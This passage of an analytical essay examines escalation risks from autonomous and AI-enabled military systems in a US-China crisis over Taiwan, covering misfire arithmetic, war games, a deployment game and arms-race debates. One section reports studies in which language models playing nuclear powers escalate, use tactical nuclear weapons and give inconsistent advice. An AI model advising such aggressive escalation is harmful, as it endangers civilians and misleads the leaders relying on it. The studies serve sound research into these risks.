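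*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the danger of accidental escalation to the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Nobody can impose such a pause on two navies the way an exchange can on its traders.

Leaders can misread a machine even if it never fires. Suppose that morning the American commander had let the boats defend themselves without approval, as a precaution against jamming. Chinese officers notice that the boats no longer slow down to wait for instructions and conclude that an attack is coming. An accidental shot is just as ambiguous, because Washington would have good reason to blame the software even if it had fired on purpose.

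These dangers can compound one another. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), escalation could result from a combination of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, even if no AI decides to start a conflict.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

If each encounter carries a 0.1% chance of mistaken fire, the chance that 1,000 independent encounters pass without a mistake is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one mistake is about 63%.

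| Chance of mistaken fire per encounter | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters | 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

For a boat to have less than a 5% chance of making any mistake over 1,000 encounters, its error rate would have to be about one in 20,000. Testers would need roughly 60,000 trial encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident that the boat was that reliable.

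The calculation assumes that errors in different encounters are independent, which is unrealistic for boats that run the same software. Suppose that one software version in ten has a flaw that causes mistaken fire in 1% of encounters, and the other nine never misfire. The average error rate is still 0.1%. The chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 encounters falls from 63% to about 10%, but a fleet with the flawed version would fire by mistake about ten times. Beijing might believe that one shot was an accident, but ten in a week would look like a deliberate campaign.

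The error rate would probably also rise in a crisis, because boats would meet at closer range, under jamming, with lower thresholds for self-defence. Tests in calm conditions would not measure this increase. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 1% per encounter, 100 encounters would carry about the same risk of an error as 1,000 at the lower rate.

But a mistaken shot need not lead to war. If one in 50 led to wider fighting, the risk over 1,000 encounters at the original rate would be about 2%. People also make such mistakes, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988, so uncrewed boats should be compared with crewed patrols. Uncrewed boats could still be more dangerous overall if they were cheap enough to make encounters much more frequent.

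### Losing a machine instead of a crew

The best argument that uncrewed forces make a crisis safer is that nobody dies when they are lost. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million. Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

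The United States and China have also shown restraint after incidents involving uncrewed craft. China seized an American underwater glider near the Philippines in December 2016 and returned it within days. The United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and China protested but did not retaliate with force. But the two countries also avoided fighting in 2001, after a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with a crewed American surveillance aircraft, so these incidents can't show how much difference the absence of a crew makes.

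*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) compared responses to the shooting down of a drone and of a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died.

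All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If losing a crew had made no difference, the three teams that recommended strikes would all have been in the crewed games by chance only one time in 35. The teams' discussions may explain the difference. Players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players who had lost a crew talked about resolve and recovering the bodies, and two of those teams planned to send forces into Katunia.

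Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who also chose milder responses on average when the aircraft was a drone. This held even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft survived, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

The experiment is good evidence that an American commander would tolerate losing the patrol boat in the strait. It is weaker evidence about Chinese commanders, since it included none, and about presidents, who face voters. It also covers only the side that loses a machine. If the American boat mistakenly fires on a crewed fishing vessel, people die, and the boat's lack of a crew matters little to China.

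Restraint can also encourage more attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's war games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected no retaliation. If attacks on drones were a fifth as likely to escalate as attacks on crewed aircraft but happened five times as often, the total risk of escalation would be the same. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken when repeated losses start to disrupt operations, which would happen sooner to a country with few drones.

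Drones may also calm a crisis by giving leaders better information. If Taiwan reports that an invasion fleet is loading, a drone that shows half-empty docks could prevent a panicked response. Lin-Greenberg cites the theory of "deterrence by detection", in which surveillance also discourages an attack because the attacker cannot hope to surprise its target. But this benefit depends on drones that are easy to jam or shoot down. A government that suddenly lost its view of the strait might treat the blackout as the start of an attack.

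### War games on machine speed and misfires

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game in which people played countries whose forces included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, as in the runaway reaction in the strait. The game shows that experienced planners can plausibly get into such a situation, but a single exploratory game can't measure how often they would.

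The RAND players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. That would be a poor signal in the strait, because an opponent can see signs of a crew moving to battle stations but may not see a change in a software setting. Washington could announce the change, but Beijing would have no way to verify it or to know when it had been reversed. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

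RAND also concludes that crewed systems may be better at deterring an attack, which complicates the case for uncrewed patrols. Losing a boat with no crew is less likely to escalate a crisis, but the boat is also a weaker deterrent because an enemy who sinks it may not expect the retaliation that killing sailors would bring.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, built a war game around a misfire near Taiwan, in which 214 people with national security expertise, in 48 teams, advised the US president. An American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels, and each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's stated accuracy and its crew's stated level of training. By the next move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among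 the militia.

Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the experts' choices, though 48 teams may be too few to detect a modest effect. The result is still worrying, because advisers who do not restrict a less accurate weapon more tightly give up one of the main ways to prevent mistaken fire. Teams did act differently depending on whether China responded to the misfire by trying to escalate or by trying to preserve the status quo, so a misfire does not lead automatically to war.

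### Language models in simulated crises

A language model might summarise the encounter for a general or list possible responses, but it would not normally steer a patrol boat. The US military has already used Claude within its Maven targeting system. Experiments with these models therefore concern the advice leaders receive after a shot is fired more than the speed of the machines that fire it.

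Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same game by simulating whole teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose actions about as often as the human teams did for 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 for 10, and GPT-4o for 9. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The models were therefore poor predictors of what a particular kind of leader would do.

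In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one language model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each model ten times per scenario, for a total of 150 simulations. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and built up their forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1–0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%.

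All of these models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that it did not have to honour. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

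GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. If deadlines do have this effect, a commander who asks for advice "within ten minutes" might get more aggressive advice because of the time limit alone.

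Payne's games also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it had been a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident. But the choices it had made deliberately, a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, had already left little room for error, which made an accident much more dangerous.

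League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, question whether this behaviour comes from the models or from the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they simulated a border crisis in which AI players set their own goals and could make any move they described. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed. They ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. Even if assigned goals explain the escalation, that would not be very reassuring about Taiwan, because both governments have firm goals that they would probably give to any AI adviser.

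The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of long games and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23% of answers. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended use in more than 1.9% of its answers. Payne's much higher figures count whole games, in which a model has many turns to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

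Inconsistency may be the more practical problem. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing the order of the options each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. An officer who disliked a recommendation could keep asking until the model gave one they preferred.

Users may be able to reduce the risk of escalation with simple changes. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Adding a short instruction to consider ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making the model's output less random cut it by 48%. They did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals, and a model that always recommended backing down would also score well. An opponent who knew about the instruction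 could also exploit it.

### From simulated choices to real commands

These experiments can show that an outcome is possible and that changing one condition changes the choices people or models make, but they can't establish the probability of a war over Taiwan. Players know that nobody will die, and a scripted scenario makes them act within minutes when real leaders might wait for days. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games about combat to answer questions about deterrence or escalation control, because those political questions need different information.

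The language-model studies are also limited because they test a model that decides alone or whose recommendation nobody reviews. In a real headquarters, officers, lawyers and political leaders can reject the model's advice, although automation bias and lack of time may make them less likely to do so. A fair test would compare the decisions of experienced staffs with and without the model. A model that is usually right but slightly too aggressive could do more harm than one whose advice is so wild that everyone ignores it.

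### Safeguards and reasons to refuse them

Navies already have rules for dangerous encounters. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. In 2014 the American and Chinese navies accepted a code for unplanned encounters at sea, and the two defence ministries signed a similar memorandum. But these rules assume that ships have crews who can talk by radio, and the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its commander and crew, so it is unclear how far the rules cover uncrewed vessels.

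Additional rules for uncrewed craft could require them to identify themselves by radio, keep a minimum distance from other vessels, and stop or leave if they lose contact with their operators. Under such rules, the Chinese boat's sudden turn in the strait would have been less alarming because it would have begun farther away.

Both governments have reasons to refuse. A radio signal would help the enemy find the boats, and if the boats had to leave whenever they lost contact, the enemy could clear an area by jamming, which autonomy is meant to overcome. Beijing also objects to American military patrols near China's coast and might see agreeing to safety rules for them as accepting the patrols.

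Geographic limits would reduce the number of encounters, and halving that number would roughly halve the expected number of mistakes, just as halving the error rate would. For decades, Chinese and Taiwanese aircraft mostly stayed on their own sides of an unofficial median line in the strait. China now denies that the line exists and routinely sends aircraft across it, so it would be unlikely to accept a new line for drones. Washington would object to any limit that kept its forces out of international waters. Both would find it easier to accept a buffer that moves with each vessel, because they could do so without taking a position on who owns the sea.

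Hotlines are most useful when leaders may misread an accident. An American officer could call to say that the shot was a mistake and that the other boats have orders to hold fire, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026. But China might not answer. It declined a call from the US defense secretary after American forces shot down the balloon in 2023, and it has suspended military talks to show displeasure. Chinese leaders may also worry that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks. The caller would also need evidence. The boat's recordings might be the best available, but sharing them could reveal how its software recognises targets.

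Stopping a reaction that is over in a minute would take a pause in the software, because a phone call would come too late. For example, a rule could require an uncrewed boat that comes under fire to withdraw for two minutes before it can shoot back. A captain with 300 sailors on board could not accept such a rule, but the owner of an uncrewed boat might lose only the boat. Either military could adopt the rule without waiting for the other. The likely objection is that an enemy who discovered the rule could sink or capture the boats at little risk, and a commander who had lost several that way would want it removed.

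## Does competition weaken restraint?

The usual case that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Autonomy gives a military an advantage.
2. Each side fears that the other will take the advantage.
3. Neither side can verify that the other is holding back.
4. Therefore, each side relaxes its own limits.

All three premises are at least partly true of the United States and China. The conclusion is harder to defend, because a government that fears its rival can respond in other ways, and the limits that have loosened so far often loosened for other reasons.

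### Testing the premises

A military can often gain a good deal from autonomy without giving up its limits on it. The last-stage guidance used in Ukraine appears to make far more strikes succeed while a person still chooses the target. The argument that competition weakens restraint depends on how much more a military would gain by letting the software choose the target too. That extra gain is probably small where an operator can still see the target, but it could be large over a strait where communications are jammed.

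Speed is the other case in which the extra step might be worthwhile. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that people and machines together make the best decisions but that machines alone are faster. He quotes Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". A military in that position could feel pressure to copy a system it considers worse than its own.

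There is plenty of evidence for the fear. In NSPM-11, the White House accuses competitors of neglecting human oversight. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of a growing technological gap and said the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. More recently, Wang Ronghui wrote two articles for *PLA Daily* on "dissipative warfare", which aims to throw an enemy's military, political and economic systems into growing disorder. In Ruzic's interpretation, the articles treat the time Western forces spend on human review, certification and audits as an opening to attack.

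If American officials accept that interpretation, they have a reason to cut reviews. But certification and audits mostly take place before a war, so the Pentagon could shorten them by years and still require a person to approve strikes during one. Wang's articles also present only one author's theory, and Ruzic's claim that Chinese planners are designing their forces around Western rules goes further than two newspaper articles can support.

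The premise about verification is the strongest, because an inspector can't tell from the outside whether a drone waits for human approval. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise concludes that neither diplomacy nor technical verification is ready for military AI. Still, governments can learn something about each other's systems from exercises, purchases and captured weapons, so their uncertainty is large but not total.

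The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. A government that fears a rival's swarm can buy cheap interceptors and decoys, or build more weapons under its existing rules. The Pentagon did the latter in 2023, when it reissued Directive 3000.09 with the senior reviews intact and, seven months later, announced Replicator as an answer to the PLA's numbers. In November 2024, despite the rivalry, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each had reason to want that limit whatever the other did, since neither would want a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf.

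### A two-player game

A simple game shows when fear should lead to deployment. Each government either deploys autonomous weapons or holds back, without knowing what the other will choose. The illustrative numbers in each cell measure how good the outcome is for each government, with the American number first.

| | China holds back | China deploys |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
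| United States deploys | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma over autonomous weapons, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back if China holds back, and 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back if China deploys. Deploying is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both deploy and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither deployed. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, gives this structure to a negotiation over autonomous weapons involving an invented defence minister. The scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence that real governments face these payoffs.

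If the weapons are unreliable and hit ferries, decoys or friendly ships, the only side to deploy them gets just 2.5. Each side then does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or deploys. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

The best choice now depends on the chance, *p*, that the rival will hold back:

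- Holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
- Deploying is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*.

Holding back is better when *p*, the probability that the rival also holds back, is more than two-thirds. A government that is 60% confident in its rival's restraint should deploy, and one that is 70% confident should not. A small change in trust can therefore change which choice is better, which helps explain why officials on each side pay attention to articles and parades that prove very little.

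The threshold also depends on the other payoffs:

| Payoffs | How likely the rival must be to hold back before holding back is better |
|---|---|
| A lone deployer gets 4 | No level of confidence is enough |
| A lone deployer gets 2.5 | More than 67% |
| The same, but unreliable weapons also reduce mutual deployment from 2 to 1.5 | More than 50% |
| A lone deployer gets 2.5, but good defences raise the other side's result from 1 to 1.8 | More than 29% |

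The last row is the most encouraging. A government that can defend itself against autonomous weapons needs much less trust in its rivals to go without such weapons itself. Cheap interceptor drones may therefore encourage restraint more than an unverifiable promise would.

### What the game leaves out

Governments make this choice repeatedly, which can help them cooperate. Suppose they choose once a year, with the original payoffs, and both will deploy forever once either is caught deploying. If cheating is discovered after a year, a government that cheats gets 4 for one year and 2 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. Holding back is then at least as good as cheating if the government values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes five years, it has to value next year's payoff at least 87% as much. Poor verification therefore makes restraint harder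 to sustain, but not impossible. However, a government may put very little weight on next year's payoff in the week before an invasion.

The model also treats deployment as a single yes-or-no choice. In practice, a navy might use autonomous weapons against missiles but not ships, or only inside a closed area. The model treats each country as one player too, although presidents, generals, companies and legislators can want different things. A defence secretary might benefit politically from deployment even if the country would be safer without it.

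The model's most serious flaw is that it assumes the players know the payoffs. Real governments have to guess how reliable their weapons are, and the people who report on reliability often have reasons to exaggerate it. If the true value of deploying alone is 2.5 but officials believe it is 4, they will deploy when they should not.

### The reasons governments give

American documents contain direct evidence that rivalry puts pressure on limits. The April 2026 targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as one reason the military may need full autonomy. The doctrine passages in NDTV's report also say that commanders will need AI to keep the joint force's advantage.

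Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further by connecting the race to specific safeguards. In it, the Department of War calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and refers to "the AI arms race". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove when these requirements slow experiments and fielding. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law, and it tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". The department also wants its users to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for military tests.

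Hegseth used similar language in public. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying "we are blowing up these barriers", which included testing.

Pentagon policy rather than law requires the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, so the board's power could in principle extend to them. But Directive 3000.09 gives the deputy secretary the power to waive them, and there is no public evidence that the board has acted on them.

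NSPM-11 removed more safeguards than it added. The American privacy group EPIC reports in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the framework accompanying President Biden's memorandum prohibited certain uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC finds nothing equivalent in the new memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly finds that the memorandum kept its predecessor's language on accountability but dropped several layers of review before deployment. The White House ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, and that policy or the classified annex may have restored some of these limits.

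There is less evidence about China. Chinese authors cite American progress as a reason to hurry, and some appear to blame the United States for the danger of an arms race. But nobody outside China knows which limits the PLA originally had, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has relaxed them.

### Did rivalry cause the change?

A government may cite competition with China to justify a decision it made for other reasons, because the claim that China is ahead helps persuade legislators. One way to check is to look at what else changed when the rules did. The Biden administration considered China the Pentagon's most important competitor, and it kept the senior reviews and the limits on high-impact AI. The Trump administration faced the same rival and removed many of those limits. The change of administration therefore explains the timing better than the rivalry does. The comparison isn't clean,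 because during those years AI improved quickly, the PLA kept growing, and militaries learned from the war in Ukraine.

The push for speed continued under the new administration, even though China is not its first priority. According to Ruzic, the 2026 National Defense Strategy ranks deterring China second, after defending the homeland and the Western Hemisphere.

Some of the clearest cases of faster approval have little to do with competition with China. In a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and generally to complete legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. An official who refuses a request to use such a weapon must explain why in writing. The stated reason, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*,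 is to protect American airspace. Hegseth's new command for autonomous warfare was also meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology, Military Times reported.

Companies also gain from the argument. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* warns that adversaries, "especially the People's Liberation Army", are already integrating AI into their command and targeting, and that the United States risks entering a machine-speed fight "with a dial-up mindset". The warning could be correct, but Scale AI sells AI to the military, so the paper is better evidence of what the company wants the Pentagon to buy than of what the PLA can do.

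*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians use talk of an arms race to resist regulation at home and to reduce international agreements to statements of principle. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden American developers with European-style rules. An analysis from China's Fudan University also emphasises domestic control, interpreting NSPM-11 mainly as an attempt to redefine the government's relationship with AI companies after Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use".

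The two explanations can reinforce each other. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that talk of a race can create one, because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other and seems to justify the next round. An American official might exaggerate the Chinese threat to win a budget fight, and Chinese planners might then respond to the larger American budget, which would make the rivalry real.

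If China abandoned its plans for Taiwan, the Pentagon would still want counter-drone weapons, faster purchasing and many of the methods it has seen in Ukraine, but it would have much less use for long-range drones that hunt ships without a radio link. This suggests that rivalry with China explains much of the demand for particular weapons. The recent loosening of American rules has more to do with domestic politics.

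### Reasons to keep people in control

Armed forces often use less autonomy than their weapons allow. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators flew them by hand until the final dive. Just Security also found no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not ruled this out. Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

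Commanders have practical reasons for this caution. A weapon that behaves unpredictably can kill their own troops, reveal a position or start a battle too early. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, an American lieutenant colonel who works with military AI but speaks only for himself, wants doctrine to ensure that human judgment takes precedence over AI recommendations.

But military caution has limits. Scharre notes that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war from 2006 to 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. Armed forces accept such losses as part of their work, and may accept accidents with AI too.

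Schedule pressure can cut testing short, as it did for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. The Cold War was over by then, so a military can skip safety tests even without a close rival.

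Legal review also remains in place, but it can weaken without disappearing. The 10-day target for reviews applies only to counter-drone weapons. That may be enough time to review a gun that shoots down small drones over a base, but it would be very little time to judge whether a ship-hunting swarm can distinguish a ferry from a troop carrier. Extending the target to other weapons would be a clear sign that restraint was weakening.

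The Chinese Communist Party's insistence on central control gives it a reason to limit its weapons' autonomy, unless its leaders come to trust software more than they trust officers.

Companies can also refuse to take part. Dario Amodei objected to using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, partly because he said the technology was not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon can look for another supplier, so his refusal makes such weapons harder to obtain but does not prevent them.

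Many of these restraints are temporary because they depend on the weapons being unreliable. In the game, holding back can be the best choice when a lone deployer gets 2.5. That number rises as the software improves, and once it passes 3, deploying is always the better choice again. A limit adopted because the weapons are unreliable therefore needs another justification before they improve.

### Is it an arms race?

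Scharre thinks military competition in AI is dangerous, but he denies that it is an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. In an arms race, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of pressure from each other and not domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%, and potentially as high as 20–25%. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5% growth and in less than four at 20%.

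By that test, Scharre had a strong case in 2021. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI-related research in the Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of the total. AI was too small a share to drive the whole budget, though that figure doesn't measure how fast AI spending was growing. Even if the Pentagon had doubled its AI research in a year, total spending would have risen by less than 1%.

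The American figures are now less reassuring. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 would add about $49 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. If the defence budget is about $1 trillion, this would add nearly 5 percentage points to its growth that year. But Congress may not provide the money, and many drones contain little AI.

China publishes no comparable figure for military AI. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. That is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. The budget leaves out some military spending. These numbers are too incomplete to establish or rule out an arms race in AI.

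Wallace's condition about causes is just as hard to meet. If domestic politics explains much of the growth in American spending, that growth doesn't count as an arms race under his definition, however fast it is.

Horowitz objected to the term "arms race" for another reason. In 2018 he compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine because it is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019), Pascal and Hwang favored a mix of competition and cooperation, which they thought would serve American interests better than treating AI as an arms race. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that there are so many ways to measure who is ahead that a careful selection can support almost any story.

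Arbel and Tokson point out that a race needs a finish line, which military AI doesn't have. They also argue that leads in AI don't last, because rivals copy published research, hire one another's staff and train models on competitors' outputs. This argument fits chatbots better than drones. They accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking have lasted for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and practical know-how. A drone force also depends on factories, as well as on combat data that an enemy can't download.

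The opposite view is that governments can race without spending abnormally. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that when one country develops new military AI, others feel that they have to match it quickly. One of its examples is Replicator, a drone programme that apparently fell far short of its target. That makes the programme a weak measure of strength, but a rival might have reacted to the announcement long before anyone knew how many drones it would produce.

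*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) summarises a related worry, that racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Scharre largely agrees. He accepts that there could be an "arms race in speed", like the one biologists describe between predators and prey that keep evolving to outrun each other. He prefers to call the wider competition a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another less secure. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him for a podcast, Scharre has since described it as an "adoption competition". Rodriguez puts AI's share of the Pentagon budget at roughly 1%.

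"Security dilemma" describes the United States and China more accurately than "arms race" because it doesn't depend on a spending threshold that nobody can measure. It also allows for restraint, whereas people who believe they are in a race tend to see any limit as a way of losing.

### Blinding lasers and submarines

The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for restraint, partly because the United States and China both gave something up. In 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco was marketing a portable laser that could injure eyes, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. That September the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and soon cancelled the Army's rifle system. In October the members of the CCW adopted the protocol that bans the use of blinding lasers. No army has used them widely since.

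Armies gave up little by obeying the ban on blinding lasers, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. The protocol also left armies free to use lasers that measure distances, guide bombs, disable sensors or dazzle people temporarily. This freedom has caused some friction. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. China denied the accusation, and neither country used the incident as a reason to abandon the ban.

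Limits on submarines failed under much greater pressure. In 1930 the leading naval powers agreed that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. A 1936 protocol opened these rules to all countries, and Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States accepted them.

The rules restricting submarine warfare began to fail on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war on Germany. A German submarine commander, acting against his orders, sank the passenger liner *Athenia* and killed more than 100 people, apparently because he had mistaken it for an armed ship. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which gave German commanders a reason to attack without warning. By August 1940 Germany was allowing its submarines to sink almost any ship around Britain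 on sight. The United States had helped write the rules, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A submarine that surfaced to stop a ship gave up its best protection, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to save. Submarines that obeyed the rules therefore lost most of their value against enemy trade. After the war, the Nuremberg judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol. They did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and American navies had also sunk ships without warning.

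Germany had shown more restraint for a time in the First World War. It limited its submarine attacks in May 1916 after the United States threatened to break off relations. It removed the limits in February 1917, when its leaders decided they could win before American troops made a difference. A powerful neutral country can thus enforce a limit, but only while the attacker fears that country's reaction more than it values the weapon.

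| Condition | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Ship-hunting autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of breaking the limit | Low | Very high | Potentially high under jamming |
| Cost of obeying | Small, because other weapons do the job | Loss of concealment and surprise | Loss of the weapon whenever the link fails |
| Could others see a violation? | Often, from the injuries | Usually, from survivors and missing ships | Often not, because the software leaves little trace |
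| Was the line clear? | Fairly clear | Clear at first, then blurred by armed merchant ships | Disputed |

The submarine rules failed even though violations were easy to see, so better verification alone would probably not preserve a limit on autonomous weapons. The military disadvantage of obeying appears to matter more. A ban on drones that select people as targets might put the United States and China at fairly little disadvantage in a naval war over Taiwan. The disadvantage would be much greater in Ukraine, where drones hunt soldiers every day. A rule that a person must approve every attack on a ship would be closer to the submarine rules, since the side that obeyed it could lose the use of its drones as soon as the enemy jammed its communications.

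A requirement to attack only within a set area and time would restrict the weapon less, because it could still work without a communications link. It would do little to protect civilian ships inside the area, and these could quickly become hard to tell apart from warships. China plans to carry troops on requisitioned ferries, which would give American and Taiwanese commanders the same reason to attack civilian-looking ships that Britain's armed merchant ships gave the Germans.
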